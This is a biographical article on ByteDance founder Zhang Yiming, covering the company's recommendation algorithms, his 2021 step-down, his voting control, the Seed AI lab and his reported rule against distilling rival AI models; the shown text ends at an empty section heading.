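# Zhang Yiming: founder of ByteDance, chief executive until 2021, and his reported return to AI

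## Building ByteDance on recommendation algorithms, 2012–2020

Zhang Yiming (born 1983) is a Chinese software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded ByteDance, the company behind the news app Toutiao and the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. He ran ByteDance from 2012 until 2021, when he stepped down as chief executive and chairman. Press reports since then say he has returned to hands-on work, this time on artificial intelligence. ByteDance grew by using recommendation algorithms, which predict how a user will respond to each item and use those predictions to choose what to show. Zhang seldom speaks in public, and much of the reporting on him relies on leaked internal meetings or unnamed sources, so the source of each view attributed to him matters.

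Much of what Zhang has said about his early career comes from one public event, a two-hour conversation at Tsinghua University on 20 March 2018 with Qian Yingyi, the dean of its business school. In the translation in Pandaily's *Who is Zhang Yiming, Bytedance Global CEO, Maker of TikTok?*, Zhang recalled switching from microelectronics to software engineering at Nankai University in Tianjin because anyone with a computer and an internet connection could build a product and release it to users. According to Boao Forum for Asia's *ZHANG Yiming* (2016), he joined the travel search site Kuxun in 2006 and started 99fang, a search engine for property listings, in 2009. Zhang told Qian that 99fang was a dress rehearsal for ByteDance, since it was the first company where he had no superior to take problems to.

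Zhang founded ByteDance in March 2012 with Liang Rubo, a friend who had worked with him at 99fang, in a four-bedroom apartment, according to ByteDance's list of milestones. Zhang told Qian that by the end of 2011 he had concluded that phones would replace paper as the carrier of all information. Search engines already distributed information in answer to queries, and social networks distributed it through people one knows. A recommender could sort it more finely, by each user's interests. Toutiao, ByteDance's news service, used algorithms to pick articles and had no reporters or editors of its own, Qu and Shen wrote in the South China Morning Post. Readers did not have to subscribe to anything. Nobody on the staff had ever written a recommender, and Zhang taught himself how from material on the internet, according to the annotations in the Pandaily translation.

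### How the software chooses

The recommendation algorithms use a record of what each user opened, skipped, liked, commented on and watched to the end. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* estimates that TikTok would hold more than half a million records for someone who used it for an hour a day over four years, if videos averaged 20 seconds and the user skipped half of them. Age, language and location help when a user is new but matter less over time.

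An app does not have time to evaluate all its videos before a screen loads, so a quick filter first cuts them to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how the user would respond to each one, essentially from how similar users responded to similar items. It can do this without understanding what the article or video is about.

Next the system has to turn several predictions into one ranking. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described a leaked company document that shows how TikTok does it. Engineers in Beijing had written the document, "TikTok Algo 101", for colleagues without technical training, according to a newsletter report that Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, reproduces. It gives this formula for the score of a video:

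$$P_{like}V_{like} + P_{comment}V_{comment} + E_{playtime}V_{playtime} + P_{play}V_{play}$$

The Times did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the natural reading, in which each P is the predicted probability of an action, E is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value the company places on that action. Users get the videos with the highest scores. The document says that the real equation is much more complicated but, in a passage quoted by We Got This Covered, adds that "the logic behind it is the same".

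This example illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. Video A is a short cooking tip that most people will start and many will like. Video B is a longer story that fewer people will start, but those who do will keep watching.

| | Value (V) | Prediction for A | Points for A | Prediction for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
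| Seconds watched | 0.05 | 12 | 0.60 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Play | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | **1.33** | | **1.45** |

B wins because the user is predicted to watch it for longer. If the company halved the value of a second watched, from 0.05 to 0.025, A's score would fall to 1.03 and B's to 0.95, and A would go to the top of the feed, although no prediction about the user had changed. The predictions come from data, but people at the company set the values according to what they want more of. According to the document, TikTok wanted more daily users, through higher retention and more time in the app.

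The last step is to learn from what the user did. *Monolith*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance, describes a system that logs users' actions in one stream and the model's data about the user and the item in another. A program matches the two by a unique key for each request, so that every recommendation becomes a training example with its outcome attached. If a user buys something days after seeing it, the program fetches the old data from disk. The model then updates while it continues to serve users.

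Updating ByteDance's models quickly is hard because they run to several terabytes, too much to copy to the serving machines every few minutes. But most of that data is embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for individual users and items, and only a small fraction of these change in any short period. Monolith sends only the changed embeddings, about once a minute, and updates the rest of the network once a day. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes.

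Liu and colleagues tested whether updating a model more often improves its predictions. They trained a model on five days of data from a public set of advertising clicks, then fed it the next two days in slices. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks an item the user clicked above one the user ignored. AUC was about 79.4% for a model that stopped learning after the fifth day, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. These gains were small, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. They do not explain why the live gain was so much larger.

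The Monolith paper names BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other businesses, as the product that runs Monolith. The paper is good evidence of how the company's engineers think about recommendation in general, but weaker evidence about TikTok or about Toutiao when it was new in 2012.

These methods were not secret. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the leaked document for the Times, called the engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). McAuley attributed TikTok's edge to the volume of its data and to users who were happy to let software choose for them. Zhang had made a similar point at Tsinghua, saying that an internet company's technology does not stay exclusive for long, but its team and culture last.

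### From Toutiao to TikTok

Toutiao appeared in August 2012. By 2016 it claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it, according to TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017). (The Boao Forum biography of the same year gives 330 million "users", without a period, and probably counts everyone who had ever signed up.)

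ByteDance applied the method to short videos with Douyin, which it launched in September 2016. Short videos suit a recommender well because a viewer reacts every few seconds, while a news reader might take minutes. Within a year Douyin had 100 million users and a billion views a day, according to the Los Angeles news site dot.LA. ByteDance launched TikTok, the version for the rest of the world, in 2017. The launch was in May according to ByteDance's list of milestones, but in September according to dot.LA.

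In November 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a lip-sync video app with headquarters in Shanghai and a large following among American teenagers, and in August 2018 merged it into TikTok. Accounts of TikTok's growth often confuse these dates. *TikTok versus United States*, an academic study, puts the purchase in 2018. That cannot be right, because Zhang spoke of buying Musical.ly "last year" at the March 2018 event, according to the university's own report, Tsinghua SEM's *Dialogue with Dean QIAN* (2018). The timeline in ABC News' *How TikTok grew from a fun app for teens* also puts the merger nine months after the purchase, and gives the purchase price as $1 billion.

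The best user figures come from TikTok's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2020), filed in its lawsuit to stop the United States government from banning it. TikTok had 54.8 million monthly users worldwide in January 2018, 271 million that December, 508 million in December 2019 and 689 million in July 2020. The figures do not separate out users who came from Musical.ly, so the fivefold rise during 2018 is not a reliable measure of the algorithm's success. The later growth is harder to attribute to the merger.

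Caixin Global's *Upstart ByteDance Takes On China’s Internet Goliaths* (2018) reported that a financing round in late 2018 valued ByteDance at $75 billion, up from $10 billion two years earlier, and that its apps took up about a tenth of the time Chinese users spent on the mobile internet. Zhang said at Tsinghua that 10% of users were overseas and that he hoped to pass half within three years, according to the Chinese transcript on the news site Huanqiu.

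### Whether an algorithm should hold values

Zhang at first held that it was not Toutiao's business to say what people ought to read. In a December 2016 interview with the magazine Caijing, which TechNode translated, he said that media organisations have to hold values and educate people. "We don't do that," he said, because Toutiao was not a media organisation. If it had a value, he said, it was to distribute information efficiently and satisfy people's demand for it.

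Somebody has to decide what a comment or a second of viewing is worth in the scoring formula, and that decision favours some material over other material, whether or not anyone calls it editorial. This is the flaw in the position, despite its obvious attraction for an engineer. Zhang evidently knew what Toutiao's users preferred. Meng and Dai report in *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology* that he told investors at a private meeting in 2017 that viewership dropped steeply whenever internal tests showed users world affairs or science. Their account of the remark relies on the memory of investors who would not give their names.

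In September 2017 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked Toutiao by name for shutting readers inside their own tastes. By the time of the Tsinghua event, Zhang's public position had moved a long way from "We don't do that". In the portion that appears in Pandaily's *Bytedance CEO Zhang Yiming at Tsinghua University* (2020), he called the narrowing of what people see a real problem, but one that engineers could adjust for by balancing material that suits a user's known interests against material that explores new ones. He said that thousands of staff now checked content for quality. He also said that a very large platform becomes a kind of public infrastructure and owes society more than the law requires, and that Facebook used to think of itself as just a technology company.

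State television criticised Toutiao's advertisements on 29 March. On 4 April the media regulator announced "rectification measures", and Chinese media reported an order removing Toutiao and three other apps from app stores for up to three weeks, according to AFP's *Top China news app self-criticises after government crackdown*. On 10 April the regulator told ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi permanently, according to The China Project's *Bytedance*. Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's first app, offered jokes and funny videos and had some 200 million users.

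Zhang posted a public apology at about four the next morning. In the translation by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, he took personal responsibility and wrote that the company had put too much weight on technology and had failed to see that "socialist core values", the Party's official list of ideals, must guide it. He blamed a weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", a slogan of Xi Jinping's about loyalty to the Party and its leader. He promised political education for all staff, wider distribution of official media, and an increase in content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He had started the company in order to do without editors, but he also promised to strengthen the authority of the editor-in-chief.

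David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, read the letter as a *jiantao*, the self-criticism that the Party expects from people who have erred, and judged that Zhang wrote it under extreme political pressure. That seems right, since a regulator had just closed one of his apps and could have closed the others. Zhang would have had to write much the same letter whether he agreed with it or not, so we can't infer much from it about his beliefs, though it is good evidence of what the authorities wanted and what ByteDance publicly committed to do.

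His earlier remarks are a better but imperfect guide, since he was already under pressure from the People's Daily attack when he spoke at Tsinghua. They make it plausible that he sincerely thought ByteDance had spent too little on reviewing content. They don't similarly support the political passages, because his answers to Qian about the duties of platforms appealed to scale and users' interests, not Party doctrine. ByteDance's next actions are mixed evidence. In May 2018 it dropped Toutiao's old slogan, that only what readers cared about was a headline, and in August Douyin began a scheme to promote the accounts of government bodies and official media. But ByteDance also later brought back the jokes app as Pipixia, according to notes in the Pandaily translation.

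By 2020 ByteDance was very good at recommendation, which is one kind of machine learning. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model works with a limited set of word pieces and with patterns that barely change, whereas a recommender must keep up with a constantly growing number of users and items, and users' tastes can shift within a minute. Records of what people watch do not teach a model to write or reason, and ByteDance's skill in recommendation gave it no lead when the industry turned to language models.

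## Leaving office, keeping control and studying language models, 2021–2025

Zhang decided to step down as chief executive a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that turned the industry towards language models. On 20 May 2021 he told ByteDance's staff in a letter that his co-founder Liang Rubo would take over by the end of the year. The letter leaked, and ByteDance then published it on its blog, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance CEO Steps Down* (2021). Zhang must have expected outsiders to read it.

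### The reasons in the letter

In the English text from ByteDance (2021), Zhang began by admitting that he had fallen short on his old OKRs, the written objectives that staff at many technology companies set for themselves. His concerned new strategic opportunities, managing the organisation and social responsibility. He was answering colleagues who had asked why he had not updated them.

His main concern was that he was still relying on ideas he had developed before founding ByteDance. The company had succeeded by applying machine learning to phones and video at the right moment, and he traced that success to his earlier years of study and thought. He had followed machine learning closely until 2017, but since then he had mostly bookmarked articles without finding time to study them. He wrote that he sometimes had to "struggle to keep up with the discussion" in technical meetings.

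He thought the job was partly to blame, because the chief executive of a large company can end up listening to presentations, approving requests and making decisions only in reaction to events. The company then relies on ideas it already has. He also wrote that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager and preferred reading, listening to music and daydreaming to managing people.

CnTechPost's *Zhang Yiming steps down as CEO of ByteDance* (2021) summarised the letter as a plan to spend a decade learning and researching new things. The English text is less definite, and uses "next decade" for the period over which Zhang hoped to push the limits of what ByteDance could achieve. In the Chinese text, the ten years refer to his own studies. Taibo's *Zhang Yiming, founder of ByteDance, made his first public appearance* (2025) translates the passage as a plan to concentrate on learning, systematic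 thinking and hands-on experiments "for a period of ten years".

In the letter, he named virtual reality, life science and scientific computation as fields with a growing effect on people's lives, but he did not list subjects he would study. He also mentioned ByteDance's social projects in education, brain disease research and the digitising of ancient books, and said he hoped to contribute more to such work. Machine learning was the only field in which he said he had fallen behind. He did not discuss language models, although OpenAI had published its work on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a year earlier.

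### The handover and the crackdown

Zhang had begun discussing the change with a small group in March 2021. Liang, then head of human resources, had earlier led research and development and the group that made Lark, ByteDance's office software. The two planned to work together for six months.

The letter did not mention Zhang's other post, the chairmanship. In early November, Yang and Acharya (2021) reported for Reuters, in *ByteDance founder Zhang to step down as chairman*, that Liang had taken over that post too. Their source, who had direct knowledge of the matter, said the company had made the decision that year, but it was not clear exactly when Zhang had left the chair. Toh (2021) reported for CNN, in *ByteDance founder Yiming Zhang steps down as chairman*, that he had left the board altogether. ByteDance declined to comment, so the November reports relied on unnamed sources, but later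 accounts of the board confirm them.

By then Chinese regulators had spent about a year tightening their control over internet companies, and many observers thought this was why founders were stepping back. The most direct evidence in Zhang's case comes from two unnamed ByteDance investors, who told The Information, a technology news site, in May 2021 that his departure was an unfortunate but necessary response to the crackdown. A stock market listing would probably have made Zhang the richest person in China, and they thought that he and the company would become a bigger target if he remained chief executive. As investors, they were better placed to judge the risks to the company than to know Zhang's motives.

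Other founders' departures are weaker evidence. Su Hua stepped down as chief executive of the video app Kuaishou in October 2021, and Colin Huang had resigned as chairman of the online retailer Pinduoduo that March. But Huang had already stepped down as chief executive in the summer of 2020, and Jack Ma had retired as chairman of Alibaba in 2019. Both moves came before the crackdown, so some founders would probably have left without it.

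ByteDance had reason to worry about regulation. According to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Founder Zhang Exits Board as Challenges Mount*, the technology ministry had ordered it and more than two dozen other firms to search their services for illegal activity. Regulators had restricted its financial business, and new limits on after-school tutoring had forced it to lay off at least hundreds of people. But unlike Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan, ByteDance was not under official investigation.

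Good evidence also supports the reasons Zhang gave. He had been handing over responsibilities since 2020, when he appointed two executives to run the Chinese operations. He also admitted that he could not always follow technical discussions, which was unflattering and unnecessary if he only wanted a polite excuse. Rui Ma, a former technology banker who hosts a podcast on Chinese companies, told Bloomberg that Zhang was "making good on his wishes" to work on things outside the current business. The letter doesn't mention regulators, but that is weak evidence that they played no part, because a Chinese founder could hardly have written to his staff that the government was driving him out.

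Both explanations are probably partly true. Zhang's letter explains why he would want to stop running the company from day to day, but not why he would leave the board. A chairman can leave daily management to others and work on long-term strategy, which is what Zhang wanted to do. A wish to be less exposed better explains why he left the board, though nobody who took part in the decision has confirmed it publicly.

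### What Zhang kept

Zhang kept his shareholder votes after giving up his titles. Reuters reported in 2021 that he held more than 50% of the votes, which gives a shareholder voting control whatever their job title. Yang and Acharya could not establish whether his share had changed when he stepped down as chairman. In March 2024, unnamed sources again told Reuters that he held over 50%, in a report The Standard published as *What do we know about TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance*.

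TikTok put Zhang's stake in ByteDance at 21% in a May 2024 filing in its lawsuit against the United States government, according to Fortune (2024). Global investors such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic held about 60% and employees about 20%. Zhang can outvote all of them because his super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones.

ByteDance is a private company and does not have to publish how many votes each share carries. Zhang owned 21 of every 100 shares. If each of his shares carried four votes and the others carried one, he would have 84 votes to the other shareholders' 79, or 51.5% of the total. With ten votes per share, he would have 73%. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can normally replace directors, who appoint the chief executive, although investors in private companies often negotiate vetoes over some decisions.

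According to The Information's March 2025 chart of ByteDance's leadership, Liang was both chief executive and chair, while Zhang had no executive title or board seat but controlled the company through his super-voting shares. Liang was still chief executive in September 2026, when he spoke at a Lark event that Yicai Global covered in *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). He is almost certainly still chairman too, as there is no sign that anyone has replaced him. Some reference pages are out of date and still list Zhang as chairman or chief executive.

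Voting control lets Zhang decide, but it does not show how often he does. The best early account of his involvement, a late 2021 article in The Information based on people with knowledge of the matter, said he was "as active as ever inside the company" and joined senior executives in virtual meetings and group chats. He studied industry and economic trends, looked for future businesses and worked on long-term strategy. He also led the company's work on climate change and renewable energy, which suited the government's policy goals. The article does not describe him overruling Liang or running a product.

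In 2022 The Information reported that Zhang had spent much of the year overseas, mainly in Singapore. People familiar with his situation said this was mostly because of China's strict Covid-19 rules, although the move also followed the crackdown. The rules cannot fully explain why he stayed, because China dropped them at the end of 2022 and TikTok's 2024 filing still gave Singapore as his home. The filing is also better evidence than the earlier report, because it is a public document that the company had to answer for in court.

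### A late start on language models

ByteDance released a chatbot later than its rivals Baidu and Alibaba, which brought theirs out in March and April 2023. It launched Doubao, its chatbot for China, and another called Cici in the second half of that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*, published in early 2024. The newspaper also reported that Liang had told an internal meeting that employees did not talk about ChatGPT until 2023. That could mean a delay of only a few weeks, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the launch dates better show how far behind ByteDance was.

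During 2023 ByteDance formed Seed, its research division for AI models. It is unclear how much of that decision was Zhang's. A Chinese report from April 2023, reposted by Wenxuecity (2023), described him as still planning the company's major strategy. That would make him one of the people deciding, but the description is very general. The same report was much more specific about Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who met the team building Baidu's chatbot every night in the period before internal testing began.

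Most of the reporting on Zhang's own activity that year is about study. According to the South China Morning Post, the Chinese news site Jiemian reported that he had spent most of his energy in 2023 on AI, and the magazine China Entrepreneur reported that he often read OpenAI's research papers late into the night. These accounts show a strong interest and fit what he had written in 2021 about wanting time to catch up on machine learning. As the newspaper relayed them, neither mentions Zhang meeting Seed's researchers, choosing which model to build or approving a budget. The late-night reading is also hard to check, and such details are easily repeated from one profile of a founder to the next.

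The newspaper had one source of its own on Zhang's views, a person close to ByteDance who asked to remain anonymous. This person said that the people with the most sway at the company, Zhang among them, now saw AI as a battle that ByteDance could not afford to lose, and described the mentality as "all in". This is better evidence of influence, because it places Zhang in the group whose opinion set the company's priorities. It still does not attribute any particular decision to him. (The South China Morning Post belongs to Alibaba, which competes with ByteDance in AI, though the claim is not one that a rival would have an obvious reason to invent.)

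Liang made the specific decisions described in the same article. People with access to internal briefings said that he had set three objectives for generative AI in the first quarter of 2024: to recruit more specialists, improve the organisation and strengthen basic research. ByteDance was advertising more than 300 jobs in generative AI, over 100 of them in large language models. Alex Zhu, a co-founder of Musical.ly, and Zhu Wenjia, a technical leader at TikTok, had changed their responsibilities to concentrate on AI. After OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, ByteDance admitted that it was behind in video as well, saying that its own tool, Boximator, had "a big gap with leading video generation models".

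Seed narrowed the gap in text during 2024. In the podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a former Seed researcher recalled that by December the team believed it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by its own standards. The researcher said the Chinese company DeepSeek then showed that Seed's model was not good enough.

In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead basic research at Seed. Wu had been a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and a Google Fellow, one of the company's highest ranks for engineers. He was the first of several researchers Seed recruited from leading laboratories, according to an August 2026 TMTPost commentary, *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* ("Why has Zhang Yiming given 50% of his time to Seed?"). The commentary, whose 50% figure refers to 2026, also cites Chinese media reports that Seed's permanent staff passed 200 in 2024 and 300 in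 2025.

Wu reported to Liang, which is evidence that Liang was managing Seed's leadership at the time. Zhang, as controlling shareholder, may well have approved or even suggested such a senior appointment. In early 2025 ByteDance also set up Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research. Its purpose closely matches what Zhang said in 2021 about breakthroughs that incremental progress cannot produce, so he probably supported it, but that does not prove the programme was his.

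### The Zhichun speech

Zhang spoke at the opening of the Zhichun Innovation Center in Shanghai on 9 October 2025. Yicai Global (2025) called the speech his first public appearance in a while, and other Chinese media called it his first in recent years. He had founded the center with Yu Yong, a professor who created the ACM class, a well-known computer science programme at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The center is a private non-profit that recruits young people interested in computing and AI as junior research fellows, according to TechNode.

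Chinese media paraphrased the speech, so the wording may not be Zhang's. He said he had long been concerned with how to find and train talented people, and that much of their potential goes to waste. He explained this waste using the idea of overfitting from machine learning. According to Taibo, he said some people have professional knowledge and practised skills but may not be able to handle tasks that require innovation.

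A model overfits when it learns the chance quirks of its training data along with the pattern, so it does very well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Suppose a seedling is 1 cm tall and grows exactly 2 cm a week, and someone measures it carelessly for the first four weeks. One model is the straight line that best fits the measurements. A more flexible model, a cubic curve, passes through every measurement exactly.

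| Week | True height (cm) | Measured | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | none yet | 9.5 | 19 |

The curve fits all four measurements exactly, while the line misses each of them slightly. But the curve also fits the mistakes in weeks 2 and 3, and its prediction for week 4 is 10 cm too high, compared with an error of half a centimetre for the line. Engineers detect overfitting by testing a model on data they kept out of its training. They reduce it by using more varied data, choosing a simpler model or stopping the training earlier.

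Zhang's analogy compares a person to a model, and the training data is presumably the coursework and exams of a conventional education. A student who has practised one kind of problem for years may solve it perfectly but not know how to start on a problem nobody has set before. The center's method, as he described it, resembles the engineers' first remedy, which was to use more varied data. He wanted its fellows to think independently, learn through exploration and practice, take a long-term view and accept uncertainty. He had recommended something similar for Toutiao's readers in 2018, when he spoke of balancing familiar material with material that explores new interests.

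The comparison describes a common complaint about schooling well, but it also implies that training itself makes people less innovative, because an overfitted model does badly on new cases as a result of fitting the old ones too closely. Many skilled people are not innovative, but that does not mean their training made them less so, and in research a deep knowledge of the field usually helps. They may never have had the chance to practise on open problems, in which case they need more experience, not less training. Zhang's program for the center makes sense under either explanation.

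The speech is firm evidence that Zhang was putting his own effort into training AI researchers, and the decision to found the center was plainly his. But the center was outside ByteDance, and according to press accounts he spoke about education, not the company's models.

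## The rule against training on rivals' models, 2023–2026

In July 2026 Zhang told Seed's researchers that ByteDance would not use distillation to catch up with its rivals. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. His remarks, which leaked from an internal meeting, are the clearest reported case of Zhang deciding how ByteDance builds its models. At the time, American officials and AI companies were accusing other Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

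### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a weak model to get better at word problems. The developer sends a stronger model the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" and gets back "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8." The developer then trains the weaker model to reproduce that answer piece by piece. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the pieces of the answer, training reduces the quantity

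$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the weaker model gives to each piece after seeing everything before it. Suppose it at first gives a probability of 0.10 to the "4" after "12 pens make". That piece adds 2.30 to $L$. If training raises the probability to 0.60, the piece adds only 0.51. One answer teaches the model very little, but hundreds of thousands of worked answers can teach it to break up problems it has never seen.

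Language models learn from ordinary text in the same way. The saving comes from having good worked answers, which are expensive to produce. A model can learn to reason by trial and error, but if it solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the developer pays for about 100 attempts to get one good solution. A stronger model may supply one on its first attempt.

*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* ("ByteDance's Seed shares its thinking and plans for large models for the first time"), by Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin (2026), summarises a public talk that Zhu Wenjia, now one of Seed's managers, gave on 3 December 2026. Zhu said that making 100 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of synthetic training text might take enough computing to generate 1,000 trillion. A company that trains on a rival's answers leaves much of that computing to the rival. It also saves research time, because the answers show which ways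 of reasoning work.

In self-distillation, the teacher is one of ByteDance's own models. The computation is the same as in distilling a rival's model, but the practice is uncontroversial. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Self-distillation mostly moves an ability the company already has into a cheaper model, while distilling a rival's model can bring in an ability the company never learned to produce.

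### What Zhang told Seed

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu first reported the story on 5 August 2026 in The Information's *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*, citing two ByteDance employees. Zhang had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, according to *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* ("Zhang Yiming said to oppose improving ByteDance's AI models by distillation"), Yang Liang's (2026) Chinese summary of the article. At this all-hands meeting he spoke after other managers had explained why the company would not use distillation to get ahead. He said it would not take that shortcut even though it was behind its Chinese competitors. ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", he said, without saying what they were.

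The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, published similar remarks on 6 August, citing its own sources in the company. In Reuters's English version, Zhang said that AI development required "long-termism and delayed gratification", and contrasted this with using other people's output to climb the leaderboards. The same day, the Beijing News reporter Luo Yidan (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* ("Zhang Yiming: ByteDance's Seed will not rely on distillation to improve its models"), attributed the same sentence, in almost the same Chinese words, to a ByteDance insider. The two outlets may well have had the same source, perhaps the company itself, so their reports do not count as independent confirmation. But The Information's sources included employees who heard Zhang speak, and the accounts agree on the substance.

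Some headlines overstated this as a ban on all distillation. TechNode pointed out that the report described a statement to the Seed team and did not say that ByteDance had banned every form of distillation companywide. The most precise account, published on the Chinese site Guixinren on 6 August, is by the technology journalist Luo Yihang and is based on unnamed people familiar with the company's deliberations. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises it in English. In Luo's account, Seed's researchers may practise self-distillation but may not use any competitor's model as a teacher, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run. None of these accounts makes clear whether the rule binds ByteDance's other teams.

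### The data rules of 2023

Luo Yihang traces the rule to 2023, when some engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April, ByteDance began checking how staff used OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send prompts to GPT. The model team then told its members to keep GPT-generated material out of the training data. In a later review, staff sampled the outputs of ByteDance's models and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT to do their work.

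In December 2023 The Verge, an American technology site, reported from internal documents that Seed had relied on OpenAI's service in nearly every phase of developing its language model before the company told the team to stop. The commentator Hu Zhe revisited the episode in *反蒸馏* ("Against distillation", 胡说成理, 2026). Employees had discussed "data desensitisation" in internal chats and knew that they were breaking OpenAI's terms. An unnamed insider told The Verge that the company talked about keeping everything legal but really just wanted to avoid getting caught. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account on the day the article came out. A ByteDance spokesperson admitted that staff had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project, but said the company had removed it from the training data around mid-2023.

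These accounts can be reconciled, since GPT data could have entered the training set before April and stayed there until the clean-up a few months later. The Verge's report that the company told the team to stop is the best evidence that a rule existed in 2023, because it was based on documents and appeared long before ByteDance had a reputation for independence to defend.

The accounts conflict on scale. Luo's sources said some engineers used GPT for research on a smaller model, while The Verge reported that ByteDance relied on it in nearly every phase of development. The Verge's account is more believable because Luo's sources spoke three years after the events, when a clean history suited the company. OpenAI said ByteDance had used its API very little, while The Verge reported that staff often reached their usage limit. Both could be true if the limit was low.

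It is also unclear whether Zhang made the 2023 rule. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) and The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* present it as his decision, but Pekingnology's summary attributes the checks to the company and the instruction to the model team. Luo's sources do say that Zhang told Seed several times, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill," though the summary doesn't date these remarks.

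### The arguments inside Seed

According to Luo, Seed's researchers reopened the question in three major debates from 2025 onwards. Hu notes that this history comes from a single outlet and that outsiders cannot check it, although its details fit the known dates. The Information's sources also described a long-running argument, which they said intensified whenever a Chinese rival released a strong open-weight model.

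In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model reportedly trained at low cost. Some researchers at Seed thought their talent, computing power and research ability were comparable to DeepSeek's, yet their own model reasoned less well. People in the industry speculated, without proof, that DeepSeek had used text from American models. The Seed researchers proposed adding answers from leading American models to their training data to supplement ByteDance's own methods, but management rejected the proposal.

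The proposal came back around the end of 2025 with more support. American labs were using large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls kept out of China. ByteDance had trained its video model, Seedance 2.0, on large numbers of H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for worse chips. Training on a rival's answers would in effect let Seed benefit from computing power the rival had already used, and Seed could concentrate its own on approaches that had proved to work. Top management again withheld approval.

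On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which performed close to the best proprietary models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Researchers at Seed again asked to train on the outputs of frontier models, and this time some proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise. ByteDance could run those on its own servers, without fake accounts and often without breaking a licence. Zhang rejected the compromise, and Luo gives the dispute as one reason for the all-hands meeting later that month.

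This is the only one of the three decisions that Luo attributes to Zhang personally, according to Pekingnology's summary. Hu thinks Zhang was probably also behind the January 2025 refusal, because Zhang was already sitting in on Seed's technical reviews. That is a reasonable guess, but Hu has no source for it.

After the meeting, Seed made the ban on distilling K3 and other open-weight models an explicit policy. Lü Qian (2026) reported in *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* ("After Zhang Yiming's call to keep developing in-house, ByteDance held an all-hands meeting") that Seed had begun looking for unusual API use and filtering data from open-weight models more strictly. The filtering matters because API checks alone could miss distillation by a researcher running K3 on a ByteDance server, which requires no calls to an outside company.

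Seed's rule can only govern what its researchers do on purpose, so even perfect enforcement would not keep out all text generated by rivals' models. The web contains a lot of AI-generated writing, and every lab that collects web pages collects some of it. In May 2026 developers asked Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese which model it was, and it answered Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hu, who recounts this, takes it as a sign of contaminated web data, not proof that Anthropic had distilled Qwen.

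### The American accusations

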